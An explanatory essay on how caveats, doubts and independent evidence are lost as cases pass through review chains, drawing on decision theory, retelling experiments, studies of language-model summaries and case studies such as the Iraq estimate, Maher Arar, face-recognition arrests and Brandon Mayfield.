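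*On Learning with Finite Memory* (Drakopoulos, Ozdaglar and Tsitsiklis, 2012) shows that when evidence has limited strength and each person sees only the previous verdict, no set of rules can make errors vanish, even if everyone has a different rule. With the likelihood ratios in the example, no rule can make a reviewer overturn a rejection more than 25 times as often for right flags as for wrong ones, or overturn a confirmation more than four times as often for wrong flags as for right ones. Reviewers who keep correcting mistakes will therefore also keep making new ones, and if they stop changing the verdict, it may stay wrong.

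If each person sees the last two verdicts, the error rate can fall towards zero. Two verdicts have four possible combinations, so they can replace Cover's four messages. Usually everyone copies the verdict they see, but occasionally someone starts a test by departing from it, and the people who follow alternate their verdicts to signal that the test is still running. Some of them must give a verdict unrelated to their own evidence. Even then, the line never settles on the right answer with certainty, and errors fall so slowly that Drakopoulos and colleagues consider the method of theoretical interest only.

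People are also unlikely to adopt such rules by themselves. Drakopoulos and colleagues considered people who care whether their own and later verdicts are right, but care less about more distant ones. Errors still persist in every equilibrium, meaning any set of strategies where nobody would gain by changing theirs. If the verdicts were reliable, a run of identical ones would become so convincing that people would copy it and ignore their own evidence, so later verdicts would add no new information.

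The way reviewers are organised also affects how often the final decision is wrong. Tay, Tsitsiklis and Win studied networks where reports pass through a limited number of layers before they reach the centre. As these networks grow, one type of error falls exponentially while the other stays below a set limit. This does not seem to hold when people report in a line. According to Drakopoulos and colleagues, errors in a line often do not fall to zero, or fall more slowly than exponentially. In theory, it is therefore better to have additional staff report to the same decision-maker than to one another.

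### What carries over to short chains

Most of these theorems describe what happens as the line of people grows without end, but a typical review chain has two to four people, so an error rate that vanishes only after thousands of reviewers is of no use to a bank. The theorems also assume that each person has new evidence, independent of what the others found. In many chains the later reviewers see only the record, so by the data processing inequality they add no information.

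Bare verdicts have limited value here too, and the effect appears almost immediately. Suppose each reviewer in the example finds new evidence of the same quality as the first reviewer's. Each writes "confirmed" after finding strong evidence and "rejected" after finding none. After finding weak evidence, the first reviewer writes "rejected" and later reviewers repeat the verdict they received. The table compares this chain with one in which the last person sees every reviewer's grade and acts on cases that are at least 50% likely to be real. An error means either dropping a real case or acting on a wrong flag.

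| Number of reviewers | Errors in 900 flags, verdicts only | Errors in 900 flags, all grades passed on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 61 |
| 2 | 51 | 47 |
| 3 | 47 | 33 |
| 4 | 46 | 21 |

By the fourth reviewer, the chain that passes on verdicts has almost reached Hellman and Cover's limit. It can't improve much further because a reviewer who finds nothing writes "rejected", which erases any strong evidence an earlier reviewer found. Three reviewers who pass on their grades make fewer errors than an endless chain of reviewers who pass on verdicts.

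Rules that depend on a reviewer's place in the sequence can do somewhat better. For example, the second reviewer could keep every confirmation from the first and add cases with strong new evidence, and the third could then confirm only those for which they also find at least weak evidence. The three reviewers would make about 42 errors this way, compared with 33 if they passed on grades. The advantage of grades also shrinks if the reviewers' evidence overlaps, for instance because they all looked at the same dark photograph.

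### When the sender wants a different decision

So far we have assumed that everyone in the chain wants the same thing. In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modelled communication between people who want different things. In their model, a sender knows something that a receiver needs for a decision. The sender can send any message without penalty, and the receiver can't check it. Deimen and Szalay describe the sender as always wanting an action that exceeds the receiver's ideal by a fixed amount.

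In a simple example, the strength of a case runs from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. The decision-maker wants the response to match the strength, so a case of strength 40 should get a response of 40. The reviewer thinks the institution is too cautious and always wants a response 10 points higher. Each person's dissatisfaction is the square of the gap between the actual response and their own ideal, so they dislike large gaps much more than small ones.

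Suppose a reviewer wants the response to be 10 points higher than the strength of the case. If the decision-maker believed exact scores, the reviewer would write 50 for a case of strength 40. The decision-maker would learn to subtract 10, the reviewer would then write 60, and the scores would soon mean nothing. But two broad messages, "below 30" and "above 30", can remain informative. The decision-maker responds to them with 15 and 65, the midpoints of the two ranges. A reviewer with a case of strength 20 wants a response of 30, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so the reviewer has no reason to exaggerate. At strength 30, the reviewer wants 40, which is equally far from both responses.

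Under these assumptions, the number of different messages *N* that can carry meaning must satisfy

$$2N(N-1)\,b < 1$$

where *b* is the gap between the two people's aims as a share of the scale. A gap of 10 points allows two messages, and one of 2 points allows five. Once the gap reaches 25 points, the decision-maker can't learn anything from the reviewer's messages. A form with a 100-point scale may therefore produce only two or three meaningful answers, and adding more boxes won't help if reviewers and decision-makers want different things.

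According to Deimen and Szalay, Wouter Dessein proved in 2002 that in this model, letting the sender decide is better than relying on the sender's messages whenever those messages could convey anything useful. In the example with a 10-point gap, a reviewer with full authority would always choose a response 10 points above the decision-maker's ideal. A decision-maker who relies on the two messages would typically miss that ideal by about 18 points. However, institutions often require a second person's approval for reasons the model leaves out, such as protecting suspects from a single official.

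Real reviewers also have less freedom to exaggerate than Crawford and Sobel's sender. A decision-maker can open some of the files and compare them with the scores, and a reviewer caught inflating scores may lose credibility or their job. The risk of being caught makes finer messages possible, but only if somebody checks.

### The case for summaries

Institutions have good reasons to compress what they pass on. A compliance officer at the community bank in GAO's figures would need over 2,300 hours, more than a full-time working year, to reread a year's alerts at 20 minutes each. *Organization Design* uses Simon's theory of cognitive limits to explain why organisations take different forms, and Drakopoulos and colleagues accept that collecting everyone's information in one place may be impossible or impractical.

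Lack of training, like lack of time, can be a reason to pass on an opinion instead of the evidence. A commanding officer without training in face comparison may do worse with two photographs than with an examiner's opinion. This is consistent with the data processing inequality, which concerns how much information a message contains, not whether the reader can use it.

These are strong arguments for summaries but weaker ones for bare verdicts. Reading "strong", "weak" or "none" takes no longer than reading "confirmed" or "rejected", and the grade can save time later. At 20 minutes each, rereading all 900 files in the example would take 300 hours, while rereading only the 61 strong cases before acting on them would take about 20. But the grade has to mean roughly the same thing to everyone, and adding a confidence field doesn't guarantee that.

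In principle, a reviewer can summarise the evidence without any loss in a single number, the likelihood ratio. A decision-maker who knows this ratio and the starting odds can work out the same probability as someone who saw everything the reviewer saw. But the ratio is useful only for judging whether the flag is right, and the decision-maker can safely combine it with later evidence only if that evidence is independent of what the reviewer saw.

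A reviewer's reasons are useful when later evidence overlaps with earlier evidence. Suppose an examiner grades a face match as weak, and an investigator then finds a sharper photograph of the same person. If the examiner's only concern was that the first image was too dark, the new photograph may resolve it. If the examiner thought the ears looked wrong, the investigator should check them first in the new photograph. The investigator can't tell which concern the examiner had from the word "weak" alone.

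## How written caveats drop out as a case is retold

Once a reviewer has written a reservation into the handoff record, other people decide whether to pass it on. An investigator condenses a three-page report into a paragraph for a supervisor, the supervisor describes the case at a meeting, and someone drafts a request from the meeting notes. Each of them has to leave something out, and a caveat such as "The image is too dark to show the ears" is easier to omit than the suspect's name.

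### The arithmetic of repeated handoffs

Suppose each person who passes on a case keeps a particular caveat with probability 0.7. The probability that the caveat survives three handoffs is

$$0.7 \times 0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.343$$

or about 34%. Everyone in this chain keeps most of the caveats they receive, yet the decision-maker sees only about a third of them. For 90% to arrive, each person would have to keep about 96.5%.

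The economists Gordon Tullock and Anthony Downs applied this kind of arithmetic to government hierarchies in the 1960s. In *A Theory of Bureaucracy*, Downs (1964) argued that officials inevitably distort what they pass on, and that under many common conditions the distortions accumulate as the number of levels grows.

Omissions are especially hard to correct because a reader can't see that a sentence is missing the way they can see that a figure looks odd. *The Fragility of Social Learning with Noisy Messages* (2026), a mathematical study of word of mouth, treats an empty message as an "absorbing state", meaning that once one person has nothing to pass on, neither does anyone after them. A lost caveat likewise stays lost unless someone goes back to an earlier record.

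Multiplying the chances assumes that a caveat's chance of surviving each handoff doesn't depend on how it got through the earlier ones. In real chains it can, which may make overall survival higher or lower. Suppose half of all caveats have a 90% chance of surviving each handoff and the other half have a 50% chance. The average at the first handoff is still 70%, but about 43% survive all three, because most of the weaker half are lost early and the caveats that remain are more likely to survive. If every stage uses the same template, a caveat that fits it once may fit it every time, and survival could be as high as 70%. But if each summary must be shorter than the last, a caveat that fitted on a page may not fit in a paragraph, and survival could fall below 34%.

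Downs also thought that organisations need redundant channels and ways to bypass intermediate levels, even though these look inefficient. If a caveat is sent by two independent routes, each with a 34% chance of success, at least one copy arrives about 57% of the time. Two reports copied from the same summary would not be independent routes.

### What people leave out when they retell something

The psychologist Frederic Bartlett pioneered experiments on how stories change as they are retold in *Remembering* (1932). In his method, serial reproduction, one person reads a story and retells it, the next person retells that version, and so on. British participants gradually changed a Native American story to fit what they found familiar.

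Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) used the method in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* to study information about triclosan, a controversial antibacterial agent. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six media articles, then discussed triclosan with a second person, who discussed it with a third, and so on. The conversations had no time limit. There were 15 chains, most with nine or more people, and the analysis covered up to ten people in each.

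In the chain that Moussaïd and colleagues describe in most detail, the first person mentioned 30 pieces of information. Thirteen reached the next position and three reached the end, all distorted. Across all the chains, losses were heaviest at the first two positions and then settled at about 20% per handoff. Personal anecdotes and facts about side effects disappeared at similar rates, but the researchers did not count hedges separately.

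Losses were higher in an experiment with written messages. Jagiello and Hills (2018), in *Bad News Has Wings*, recruited 154 people for 14 chains of eight positions, half about nuclear energy and half about food additives. The nuclear chains lost 37% of statements at each handoff, and the food chains lost 35%. If those rates applied to caveats in a case file, between 25% and 27% would survive three handoffs. The participants were volunteers with no professional duty to get the details right, so the figures are only a rough guide to what investigators would do, but they suggest that 0.7 is not too pessimistic an assumption.

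In both experiments, alarming statements lasted longer than reassuring ones. The curves that Moussaïd and colleagues fitted to their data imply that about 24% of the negative statements about triclosan remained by the tenth position, compared with 11% of the positive ones. The share of negative statements in messages about nuclear energy also grew as the messages were passed on. Penn Today reports that retold news leaned negative in a much larger study by Shiri Melumad, Robert Meyer and Yoon Duk Kim, which used data from 11,000 participants.

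A doubt about a flag is usually reassuring, since it suggests that the customer may be honest or the suspect may be someone else. If review chains resemble these experiments, such doubts will be lost faster than the grounds for suspicion. A warning that a colleague closed a case too soon is alarming, so it may be more likely to be passed on. What participants passed on also depended on their own views. Those who considered triclosan dangerous tended to drop reassuring statements, while those who considered it safe tended to do the opposite, although the correlation was weak (0.25).

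One remedy is to let a later reader see the original material. Jagiello and Hills tested this by splitting each chain into two branches at the sixth person. In one branch, that person read the original articles and the latest message, and in the other only the message. Those who saw the articles distorted 20% of statements, compared with 61% for those who didn't. But in the nuclear chains, their messages were still more negative than those at the start, and not clearly less negative than those in the other branch. Seeing the articles corrected details better than emphasis, although with only seven chains per topic, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate improvement in emphasis.

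### Shortening a summary of a summary

A caveat could disappear because the text got shorter or because many people retold it in turn. Horta Ribeiro, Gligorić and West (2019), in *Message Distortion in Information Cascades*, separated these causes. They paid online workers to shorten 16 abstracts of medical papers, each about 2,000 characters long, in five steps to 1,000, 500, 250, 125 and finally 64 characters. In eight chains per abstract, each worker saw only the previous worker's summary. Other workers wrote summaries of the same lengths directly from the abstract.

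The chained summaries preserved fewer facts than the direct summaries, and the drop was largest for the main conclusion. At a given length, the chained summaries stated that conclusion correctly about 25 percentage points less often. Less important facts, such as who took part in the trial, made up a larger share of their fully preserved facts than in the direct summaries.

One abstract reported that coffee drinkers had a higher risk of death, but that the association reversed once the researchers accounted for smoking and other factors. In one chain of summaries, this qualification became harder to follow with each summary, and the last one contradicted the paper. Losing a caveat like this leaves readers with the wrong conclusion, which is worse than too much confidence in the right one.

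The results also show that a constant survival rate of 0.7 is a convenient simplification. Key words that had survived earlier steps became more likely to survive the next one, like the sturdy caveats above. Facts became less likely to survive, perhaps because workers could repeat a word from a sentence whose meaning they had lost.

One advantage of chains was that a good early summary could be easier to work from than the jargon-filled original. Workers who received the best summaries preserved most kinds of fact, though not the conclusion, at least as well as those who read the abstract. In the later steps, summaries that kept more of the original wording also lost less of the meaning. This favours copying a caveat word for word, even where the rest of the file needs paraphrasing.

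Messages don't always deteriorate as they are retold. Schachter and Burdick (1955), in *A field experiment on rumor transmission and distortion*, planted a rumour in a real community and found no sign of distortion, although laboratory chains had led them to expect it. People in a community can hear the same rumour from several others and compare versions, whereas a participant in a chain hears it once. A commanding officer who receives one summary of a case is closer to the participant in the chain.

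### How certainty and sources disappear

People can repeat a claim accurately and still leave out how sure anyone was of it. Dubois, Rucker and Tormala (2011), in *From Rumors to Facts, and Facts to Rumors*, argued that this happens because a belief is more prominent in people's minds than their certainty about it. In one experiment, described by the Kellogg School of Management, participants passed along a rumour that a restaurant used worm meat in its burgers. The first people in the chain learned that the source was very unsure, but later people did not, and they became much less willing to eat there.

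Retelling can remove confidence as well as doubt. When participants passed along a confident hotel recommendation, the message stayed positive but lost its certainty, and people became less likely to want to book. In a review chain, a well-founded confirmation could likewise come to sound less certain, and a tentative one more certain. Participants communicated certainty better when the experimenters drew attention to it, so some of the loss seems to happen because people aren't thinking about it.

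Retelling can also make a source look closer than it is. *It happened to a friend of a friend* describes experiments on "source shortening", in which people who had heard a story from a friend of a friend said it came from a friend. The shorter attribution made the rumour seem more plausible. In a case file, "the examiner thought the software's candidate resembled the man in the video" can become "the examiner identified him". Someone who reads only the second version has no reason to ask about the software.

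### Summaries written by language models

Language models now write many summaries that people used to write. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) tested what happens when one model's summary becomes the next model's source. They gave an invented 195-word news article to Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash and asked it to share the important parts with the next AI agent. A fresh copy of the model received the result with the same instruction, and so on for 100 steps. They ran the chain 100 times.

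The researchers tracked 26 facts and phrases from the article, including two hedges: a councilman's claim that the budget was "likely to increase" and the mayor's acknowledgement of concerns about other priorities. On average, 8.8 of the 26 (34%) survived to the end. The city's name survived every time. About half of the hedges were gone after one handoff. If that rate continued, about 13% would survive three.

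Most of the loss came in the first 20 steps, and the final texts were only about 50 words long. At the end, the researchers asked the model to rewrite the message for a human reader. This recovered almost nothing, as we would expect from the data processing inequality.

A second experiment tracked how confident a text sounded. The researchers wrote ten versions of a short passage about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very tentative to absolutely certain, and ran 100 chains for each. On a confidence scale from 0 to 10, the versions started between 2.4 and 7.2 and all ended close to 4.4.

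If a model rewrites a hesitant match and a strong match in the same moderately confident tone, the reader can no longer tell them apart. This problem is different from overconfidence, because a reader who corrects for overconfidence still can't recover the difference. Readers may also not notice anything wrong, since people in the study rated text from the chains as more credible and polished than the originals but remembered its facts less well.

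Disagreement also faded. One passage set out three views on data privacy, and its final versions kept an average of 0.91 of the three. All the originals acknowledged that each option had drawbacks, but only 59% of the final versions did. The model tended to turn views that people held into parts of a neutral framework. A similar rewrite of a file that recorded one examiner's disagreement with another might leave only a list of "factors to consider".

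These experiments used invented texts and an instruction to select what was important, which allowed the model to leave material out. An instruction to copy every reservation might have preserved more of them, but Ghafouri and Ferrara used the same instruction throughout. Their chains were also much longer than an ordinary review chain, so the half-life of the hedges is the most relevant figure for an institution that uses a model to summarise a file once or twice.

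Even one summary can remove a qualification. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries from ten models with the original scientific texts. They looked for conclusions broader than the original, such as a change from "the treatment was effective in these patients" to "the treatment is effective". DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries by human experts.

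Developers have since replaced most of these models, so the percentages apply to an earlier generation. But the newer models in the study tended to do worse than the older ones, so general improvements may not solve the problem. The change of tense is easy to miss in a case file as well. "The examiner found a resemblance in this image" describes one comparison, while "the suspect resembles the man in the image" reads as a fact about the suspect.

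### The 2002 intelligence estimate on Iraq

Qualifications disappeared between two versions of a US intelligence assessment of Iraq's weapons programmes. Intelligence agencies completed the classified estimate in October 2002 and issued a public white paper a few days later. The US Senate Select Committee on Intelligence compared the two in its 2004 report on prewar intelligence.

| Subject | Classified estimate | Public white paper |
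|---|---|---|
| Banned weapons programmes | "We judge that" Iraq has continued them | Iraq has continued them |
| Chemical weapons | Probably 100 to 500 tonnes, although the agencies had little specific information | Probably a few hundred tonnes |
| Aluminium tubes | The Energy Department thought they were probably not for the nuclear programme | "Some" specialists thought they were for conventional weapons |
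| Drones | Air Force intelligence disagreed that their main purpose was to deliver chemical or biological weapons | "Most analysts" thought they were probably for biological weapons |

Removing "we judge that" turns a judgement into a statement of fact. The committee concluded that the agencies had misrepresented their judgements to the public by removing such caveats.

The loss is subtler in the last two rows, where a careful reader of the white paper could tell that some people disagreed but not who they were. The Energy Department employed experts on the centrifuges that the tubes were supposedly for, and the Air Force knew a great deal about drones. The phrase "most analysts" encourages readers to judge the dissent by how many people shared it, when the identity of the dissenters was a good reason to take it seriously.

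Some qualifications had weakened before the public version. A 2014 retrospective by the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, found that the estimate's executive summary omitted several qualifiers and that the conclusions became more definite as the draft moved up the chain of command.

Members of Congress, unlike the public, could read the classified estimate, including its dissents, before they voted that month to authorise the war. The doubts took more effort to find than the conclusions. The comparison does not show that fuller caveats would have changed the vote, since many politicians had other reasons for their position.

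### Maher Arar and information sent without conditions

In September 2002, American officials detained Maher Arar, a Canadian engineer born in Syria, while he changed planes in New York. They sent him to Syria, where officials tortured him and held him for almost a year. A Canadian commission of inquiry led by a judge, Dennis O'Connor, reported on the case in 2006.

O'Connor found that the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) had given American agencies the contents of an entire investigation database without screening the material for relevance and reliability, and without attaching caveats. In intelligence work, a caveat is usually a written condition on how the recipient may use the information, such as a requirement to ask before passing it on or using it in legal proceedings. It need not express any doubt about the content.

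Reservations about the content were missing too. Canadian investigators regarded Arar as a person of interest, meaning they wanted to know more about him. But when they asked American border officials to look out for him and his wife, they described the couple as Islamic extremists suspected of links to al-Qaeda. O'Connor found no basis for this. The police also wrongly told the Americans that Arar had been near Washington on 11 September 2001.

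In this case, the first handoff already contained a label much stronger than the evidence, so the problem was not the gradual loss of a well-written reservation. A condition on use might still have helped. If American officials had needed permission before relying on the material to deport someone, their request would have given Canadian investigators an occasion to explain how little evidence they had.

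O'Connor could not establish exactly why the Americans acted, because the US government did not take part in the inquiry. He thought they had very likely relied on information from the RCMP. They may also have had other information, so it is uncertain whether caveats would have kept Arar out of Syria.

### Arrests after face recognition searches

After watches were stolen from a Detroit shop in 2018, an examiner searched for the thief's face using a still from the shop's security video. The resulting Michigan State Police report led to Robert Williams's arrest. According to Kashmir Hill's 2020 *New York Times* article, *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm*, the report stated in bold capital letters that it was "not a positive identification". It described the match as only an investigative lead, not probable cause for an arrest.

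A Detroit detective then put Williams's photograph in a set of six and showed it to a woman who worked for the shop's security contractor. She picked Williams, but she had not been in the shop during the theft and knew the thief's face only from the same video.

Williams's later lawsuit accused the detective of leaving crucial facts out of the warrant request, including the poor quality of the image and that the woman had not witnessed the theft. A magistrate approved the warrant, and officers arrested Williams in front of his family in January 2020. The state police had put their caveat in capitals, but the magistrate, who most needed to know how weak the evidence was, received a different document. Detroit's settlement requires investigators to attach the original lead report to a warrant request, so the magistrate no longer has to depend on the investigator's retelling.

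Sometimes a retelling omits the face recognition search entirely. In 2022, police in Georgia arrested Randal Quran Reid for thefts in Louisiana, a state he said he had never visited. The *New York Times* reported that a Louisiana detective had used face recognition, but the sworn statement for the warrant attributed the identification to "a credible source". This is an extreme case of source shortening. A judge who reads that phrase will probably imagine a person who knows the suspect, and will not think to ask about image quality or database size.

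These omissions extend beyond a few departments. *Arrested by AI*, a *Washington Post* investigation published in January 2025, examined 23 police departments with detailed records of their use of face recognition and found that 15 had arrested people identified by the software, with no other evidence linking them to the crime. Police called an uncorroborated result a "100% match" in one report, and wrote in another that officers had used the software to identify a suspect "immediately and unquestionably". The sample depended on which departments kept and released records, so it doesn't show how common such arrests are nationally.

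An investigator can also follow the warning to seek evidence beyond the software's match and still arrest the wrong person. New York police arrested Trevis Williams in April 2025 after a face recognition search and after the victim picked him out from photographs. The victim's identification seemed to provide the extra evidence, but the victim had described a man about eight inches shorter, according to the *New York Times*.

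### Why a standard warning stops informing

The warning in Robert Williams's case was true, clear and easy to see, but an examiner would have attached the same words to an excellent match. A sentence that appears on every report is equally likely to appear whether the match is right or wrong, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it doesn't change the odds that the match is right.

Suppose 20 of 100 lead reports name the wrong person. If all 100 have the same warning, a reader knows only that each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If examiners instead write a warning only when they see a specific problem, they might do so on 15 of the 20 wrong reports and 8 of the 80 right ones. A report with a warning would then be wrong 65% of the time (15 out of 23), and one without a warning about 6% of the time (5 out of 77). An investigator can use these specific warnings to tell which cases need more work.

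A universal warning doesn't distinguish one case from another, but it still has uses. New detectives can learn from it that the software makes mistakes. It can also set a rule about what counts as grounds for arrest, and make it harder for someone to claim later that they didn't know. The institution may also print it for legal protection.

Experienced readers have little reason to reread a standard caveat, and a person summarising the report has good reason to cut it. Cutting it can do harm because the next reader may be a magistrate who has never seen one of these reports. A hurried investigator may also cut the whole block of small print, which may include a specific remark about the ears.

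Detroit's current lead report includes both a standard warning about the database and a list of the defects in the particular image. The list can inform a reader because it differs from case to case. But if most probe images come from dim security cameras, "low light" will appear on most reports and gradually become another standard phrase. To show that an image is unusually bad, an examiner then has to explain what the darkness hides, for instance by writing that neither ear is visible and that the comparison rests on the jaw and nose.

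## How repeated agreement is mistaken for new evidence

When a file contains signatures but no reasons, a decision-maker can't tell from the signatures whether the later reviewers reopened the image or just copied the first verdict. The decision-maker may still treat two or three signatures as two or three pieces of evidence.

### Two signatures from one look

In the example, the first reviewers confirm 72 of the 90 right flags (80%) and 162 of the 810 wrong ones (20%). A "confirmed" verdict therefore has a likelihood ratio of 4. It raises the probability that a flag is right from 10% to 31% (from odds of 1:9 to 4:9).

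Suppose a second reviewer who is just as good examines new evidence without relying on the first verdict. If this reviewer also confirms the flag, the odds rise by a factor of 4 again:

$$\frac{1}{9} \times 4 \times 4 = \frac{16}{9}$$

which means a probability of 64%. But if the second reviewer merely copies the first, the second signature appears on every confirmed flag, right or wrong. Its likelihood ratio is 1, and the probability stays at 31%.

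A decision-maker who assumes the two reviewers are independent will still calculate a 64% chance that a confirmed flag is right. If the institution acts on anything above 50%, it will act on all 234 confirmed flags, of which 162 are wrong. Two independent reviewers would both have confirmed only about 90 flags, of which 58 would have been right.

The second signature also makes the first reviewer's doubt harder to find. About 173 of the 234 confirmations rest on weak evidence, so the reviewers who wrote them may have hoped a colleague would look again. Anyone who later learns of the doubt will probably assume the second reviewer resolved it.

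Even occasional copying weakens a second signature as evidence. If second reviewers copy the first half the time and judge independently the other half, a flag with two signatures has a 40% probability of being correct. Selective recording has a similar effect. If an office asks up to three colleagues, stops when one agrees with the first reviewer, and files only the agreement, the probability is 47%, even if everyone judges independently.

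An institution can look for copying in its own figures. In the example, independent second reviewers would agree with only 38% of the first reviewers' confirmations, so a second stage that agreed with 99% of them would be suspicious. (High agreement is less suspicious where the first reviewers are very accurate.)

### How it can be rational to ignore your own evidence

A reviewer may copy earlier reviewers out of laziness or concern for reputation, but a careful person who wants only to be right may do so too. The economist Abhijit Banerjee showed this in 1992, and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch showed it separately that year in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. In an information cascade, people do best by following those ahead of them, whatever their own evidence suggests.

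A game with two urns shows how this happens. One urn contains two red balls and one blue, and the other contains two blue and one red. The organiser picks an urn at random. People take turns drawing a ball, putting it back, and announcing which urn they think it is. They hear each other's guesses but don't see each other's draws.

1. The first person draws red. The red urn is now twice as likely as the blue one, so this person says "red", and everyone can infer the draw.
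2. The second person also draws red and says "red". With a blue ball, this person would have had one draw on each side. If people settle ties by their own draw, the second guess also reveals what the person drew.
3. The third person draws blue. Two red draws and one blue still favour the red urn by 2 to 1, so the right guess is "red". A third person with a red ball would have said the same.
4. The fourth person therefore learns nothing from the third guess and faces the same choice as the third person did. So does everyone after that.

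After ten people have said "red", their announcements still provide evidence from only two draws. The first two people to agree are wrong one time in five, and everyone after them repeats the mistake. If 101 people instead showed their draws and chose the majority color, they would be wrong less than once in a thousand games.

Everyone in this line has reasoned correctly. The third person is more likely to be right by saying "red", but then later people don't learn about the blue ball. If the third person had said "red, but I drew blue", the fourth would have known that the count was two to one. A fourth person with a blue ball would then have faced a tie and gone by their own draw, and the cascade would not have started. Recording a reservation can therefore be useful even when it doesn't change the verdict.

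Bikhchandani and colleagues also used cascades to explain why mass behaviour can reverse suddenly. A long run of agreement may rest on so little evidence that a small amount of new public information can overturn it.

When most flags are wrong, a cascade can begin with the first reviewer. Suppose reviewers must write "confirmed" only if a flag is more likely right than wrong. In the example, a reviewer who finds favourable evidence calculates a 31% probability that the flag is right and writes "rejected". A reviewer who finds unfavourable evidence also writes "rejected", so the second reviewer learns nothing from the first verdict. The second reviewer reasons the same way, and the chain rejects all 900 flags. If both had reported which way their own evidence pointed, they would have identified 90 flags that each had a 64% chance of being right.

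### What people do in experiments

In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, Anderson and Holt (1997) played the urn game with groups of six and paid participants for correct guesses. In the version described above, cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds where earlier guesses leaned far enough towards one urn that it was rational to follow them.

The same behaviour can have other causes. Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, tested in an experiment whether participants weighed the evidence by Bayes' rule and found little support for this. A simple rule, "follow your own signal", explained the choices much better.

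*Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Georg Weizsäcker, 2010) pooled data from 13 experiments. When participants would have done better to follow others than their own evidence, they usually followed their own evidence. On average, they went against it only when the odds that it was misleading exceeded 2 to 1.

This stubbornness hurts the person who shows it but helps the group by revealing more private evidence. However, participants in these games received their evidence free, while a second reviewer has to spend time opening the file and may reasonably wonder whether it is worth the trouble once a colleague has decided. In theory, if evidence costs anything, only the first person should buy it and everyone else should follow that person's decision. Dorothea Kübler and Weizsäcker tested this in 2004 and found that participants bought more evidence than the theory predicted, but these participants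 had no queue of other cases to review.

The final decision-maker may make the opposite mistake and give other people's agreement too much weight. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann (2019) asked participants to estimate a number from several reports that partly repeated the same information. Participants had what they needed to remove the overlap, but many counted the repeated information more than once. A decision-maker who doesn't know how the second reviewer worked has even less chance of correcting for overlap.

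### The fingerprint identification of Brandon Mayfield

On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a plastic bag of detonators in a stolen van and sent images of fingerprints abroad through Interpol. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006) describes how the FBI matched one of the prints on the bag to the wrong man.

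An FBI examiner, Terry Green, marked features on the print and searched databases covering more than 47 million people. The software returned 20 candidates from the criminal file. The fourth was Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer whose prints were on file because he had been arrested as a teenager on a charge that a court later dismissed.

The print really came from Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian who was not in the database, so the search could return only wrong candidates. If only one person in ten million had a print this similar by chance, a database of 47 million would contain four or five such people. Everyone who checked Green's work was looking at a candidate the software had selected because it resembled the print.

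While Green was still comparing the prints, his unit chief, Michael Wieners, looked at the screen and said the comparison looked good. Green decided that the print was Mayfield's and, as was usual at the laboratory, did not compare the remaining candidates. FBI rules required a second examiner to verify the identification. Wieners chose John Massey, a retired examiner with 35 years of experience. Massey knew that a colleague had already made the identification, and he agreed with it. The rules did not require him to record what he saw or his reasoning.

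The upper left part of the print did not match Mayfield's, and Wieners later said that this gave him "heartburn from the get-go". Green attributed the mismatch to a separate touch, perhaps by another finger, and Wieners accepted this without fully examining the print himself.

Two other examiners looked at the prints informally. One found the comparison too difficult to finish in the time available. The other noticed the mismatch in the upper left and did not think it came from a separate touch, but also ran out of time and returned the prints. This examiner may have mentioned concerns to Green in passing. Another unit chief then reviewed the report, but only for its format and required contents.

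Three of these six people agreed with the identification, and all three appeared in the affidavit that later went to a judge. It described a "100% identification" by Green, verified by Massey and Wieners, and did not mention the two informal examiners.

On 13 April, the Spanish police reported that their own comparison was "negativo". Green and Wieners looked again and reached the same conclusion as before. Two days later, the FBI laboratory told colleagues that it was "absolutely confident", although it did not yet know why the Spanish disagreed. It did not ask an uninvolved examiner to start afresh. The director of the Spanish laboratory then explained that his examiners' objection concerned the upper left of the print, which had already worried people at the FBI.

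Wieners flew to Madrid and presented the FBI's case to about ten Spanish officials on 21 April. The Spanish examiners had found eight points of similarity but also differences they could not explain. The FBI's representative in Madrid wrote the next day that all the Spanish personnel "seemed satisfied" with the identification. He later told investigators that one examiner had argued against it and had never said he was persuaded. Two Spanish officials who were present denied that anyone on their side had agreed and said they had only promised to look again.

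The affidavit told the judge that the preliminary Spanish findings were inconsistent with the FBI's and that the Spanish analysis would continue. But it also said that the Spanish were believed to be satisfied with the identification after the meeting, which presented an unresolved disagreement as something close to another confirmation.

The fingerprint also influenced how investigators read the other evidence. They found no record that Mayfield had travelled abroad. The affidavit suggested that he might have used false documents, and then gave the likelihood of false documents as a reason to think he might flee. An FBI supervisor told the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General that this likelihood was based on a covert search of Mayfield's home, but the wording predated the search. The witnesses identified no evidence for it except the fingerprint. A reader of the affidavit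 could easily take the fingerprint and the false documents as two separate reasons for suspicion.

The FBI arrested Mayfield on 6 May as a material witness, a status that allows the government to hold someone whose testimony it needs. He spent two weeks in jail. On 19 May a court-appointed expert agreed with the FBI that the print was Mayfield's. The same day, the Spanish police told the FBI that they had identified Daoud. The court released Mayfield to home detention the next day, and the FBI withdrew its identification on 24 May.

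Some of the outside experts the FBI consulted thought that knowing Green's conclusion had tainted Massey's verification. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General found no compelling evidence of this. Massey declined an interview and had left no notes of his reasoning, and the court's expert made the same mistake without any FBI colleague to contradict. The Inspector General thought the main causes of the error included the unusual similarity of the two men's prints and the examiners' habit of reasoning backwards. They had seen clear details in Mayfield's print and then "found" them in unclear parts of the print from the bag.

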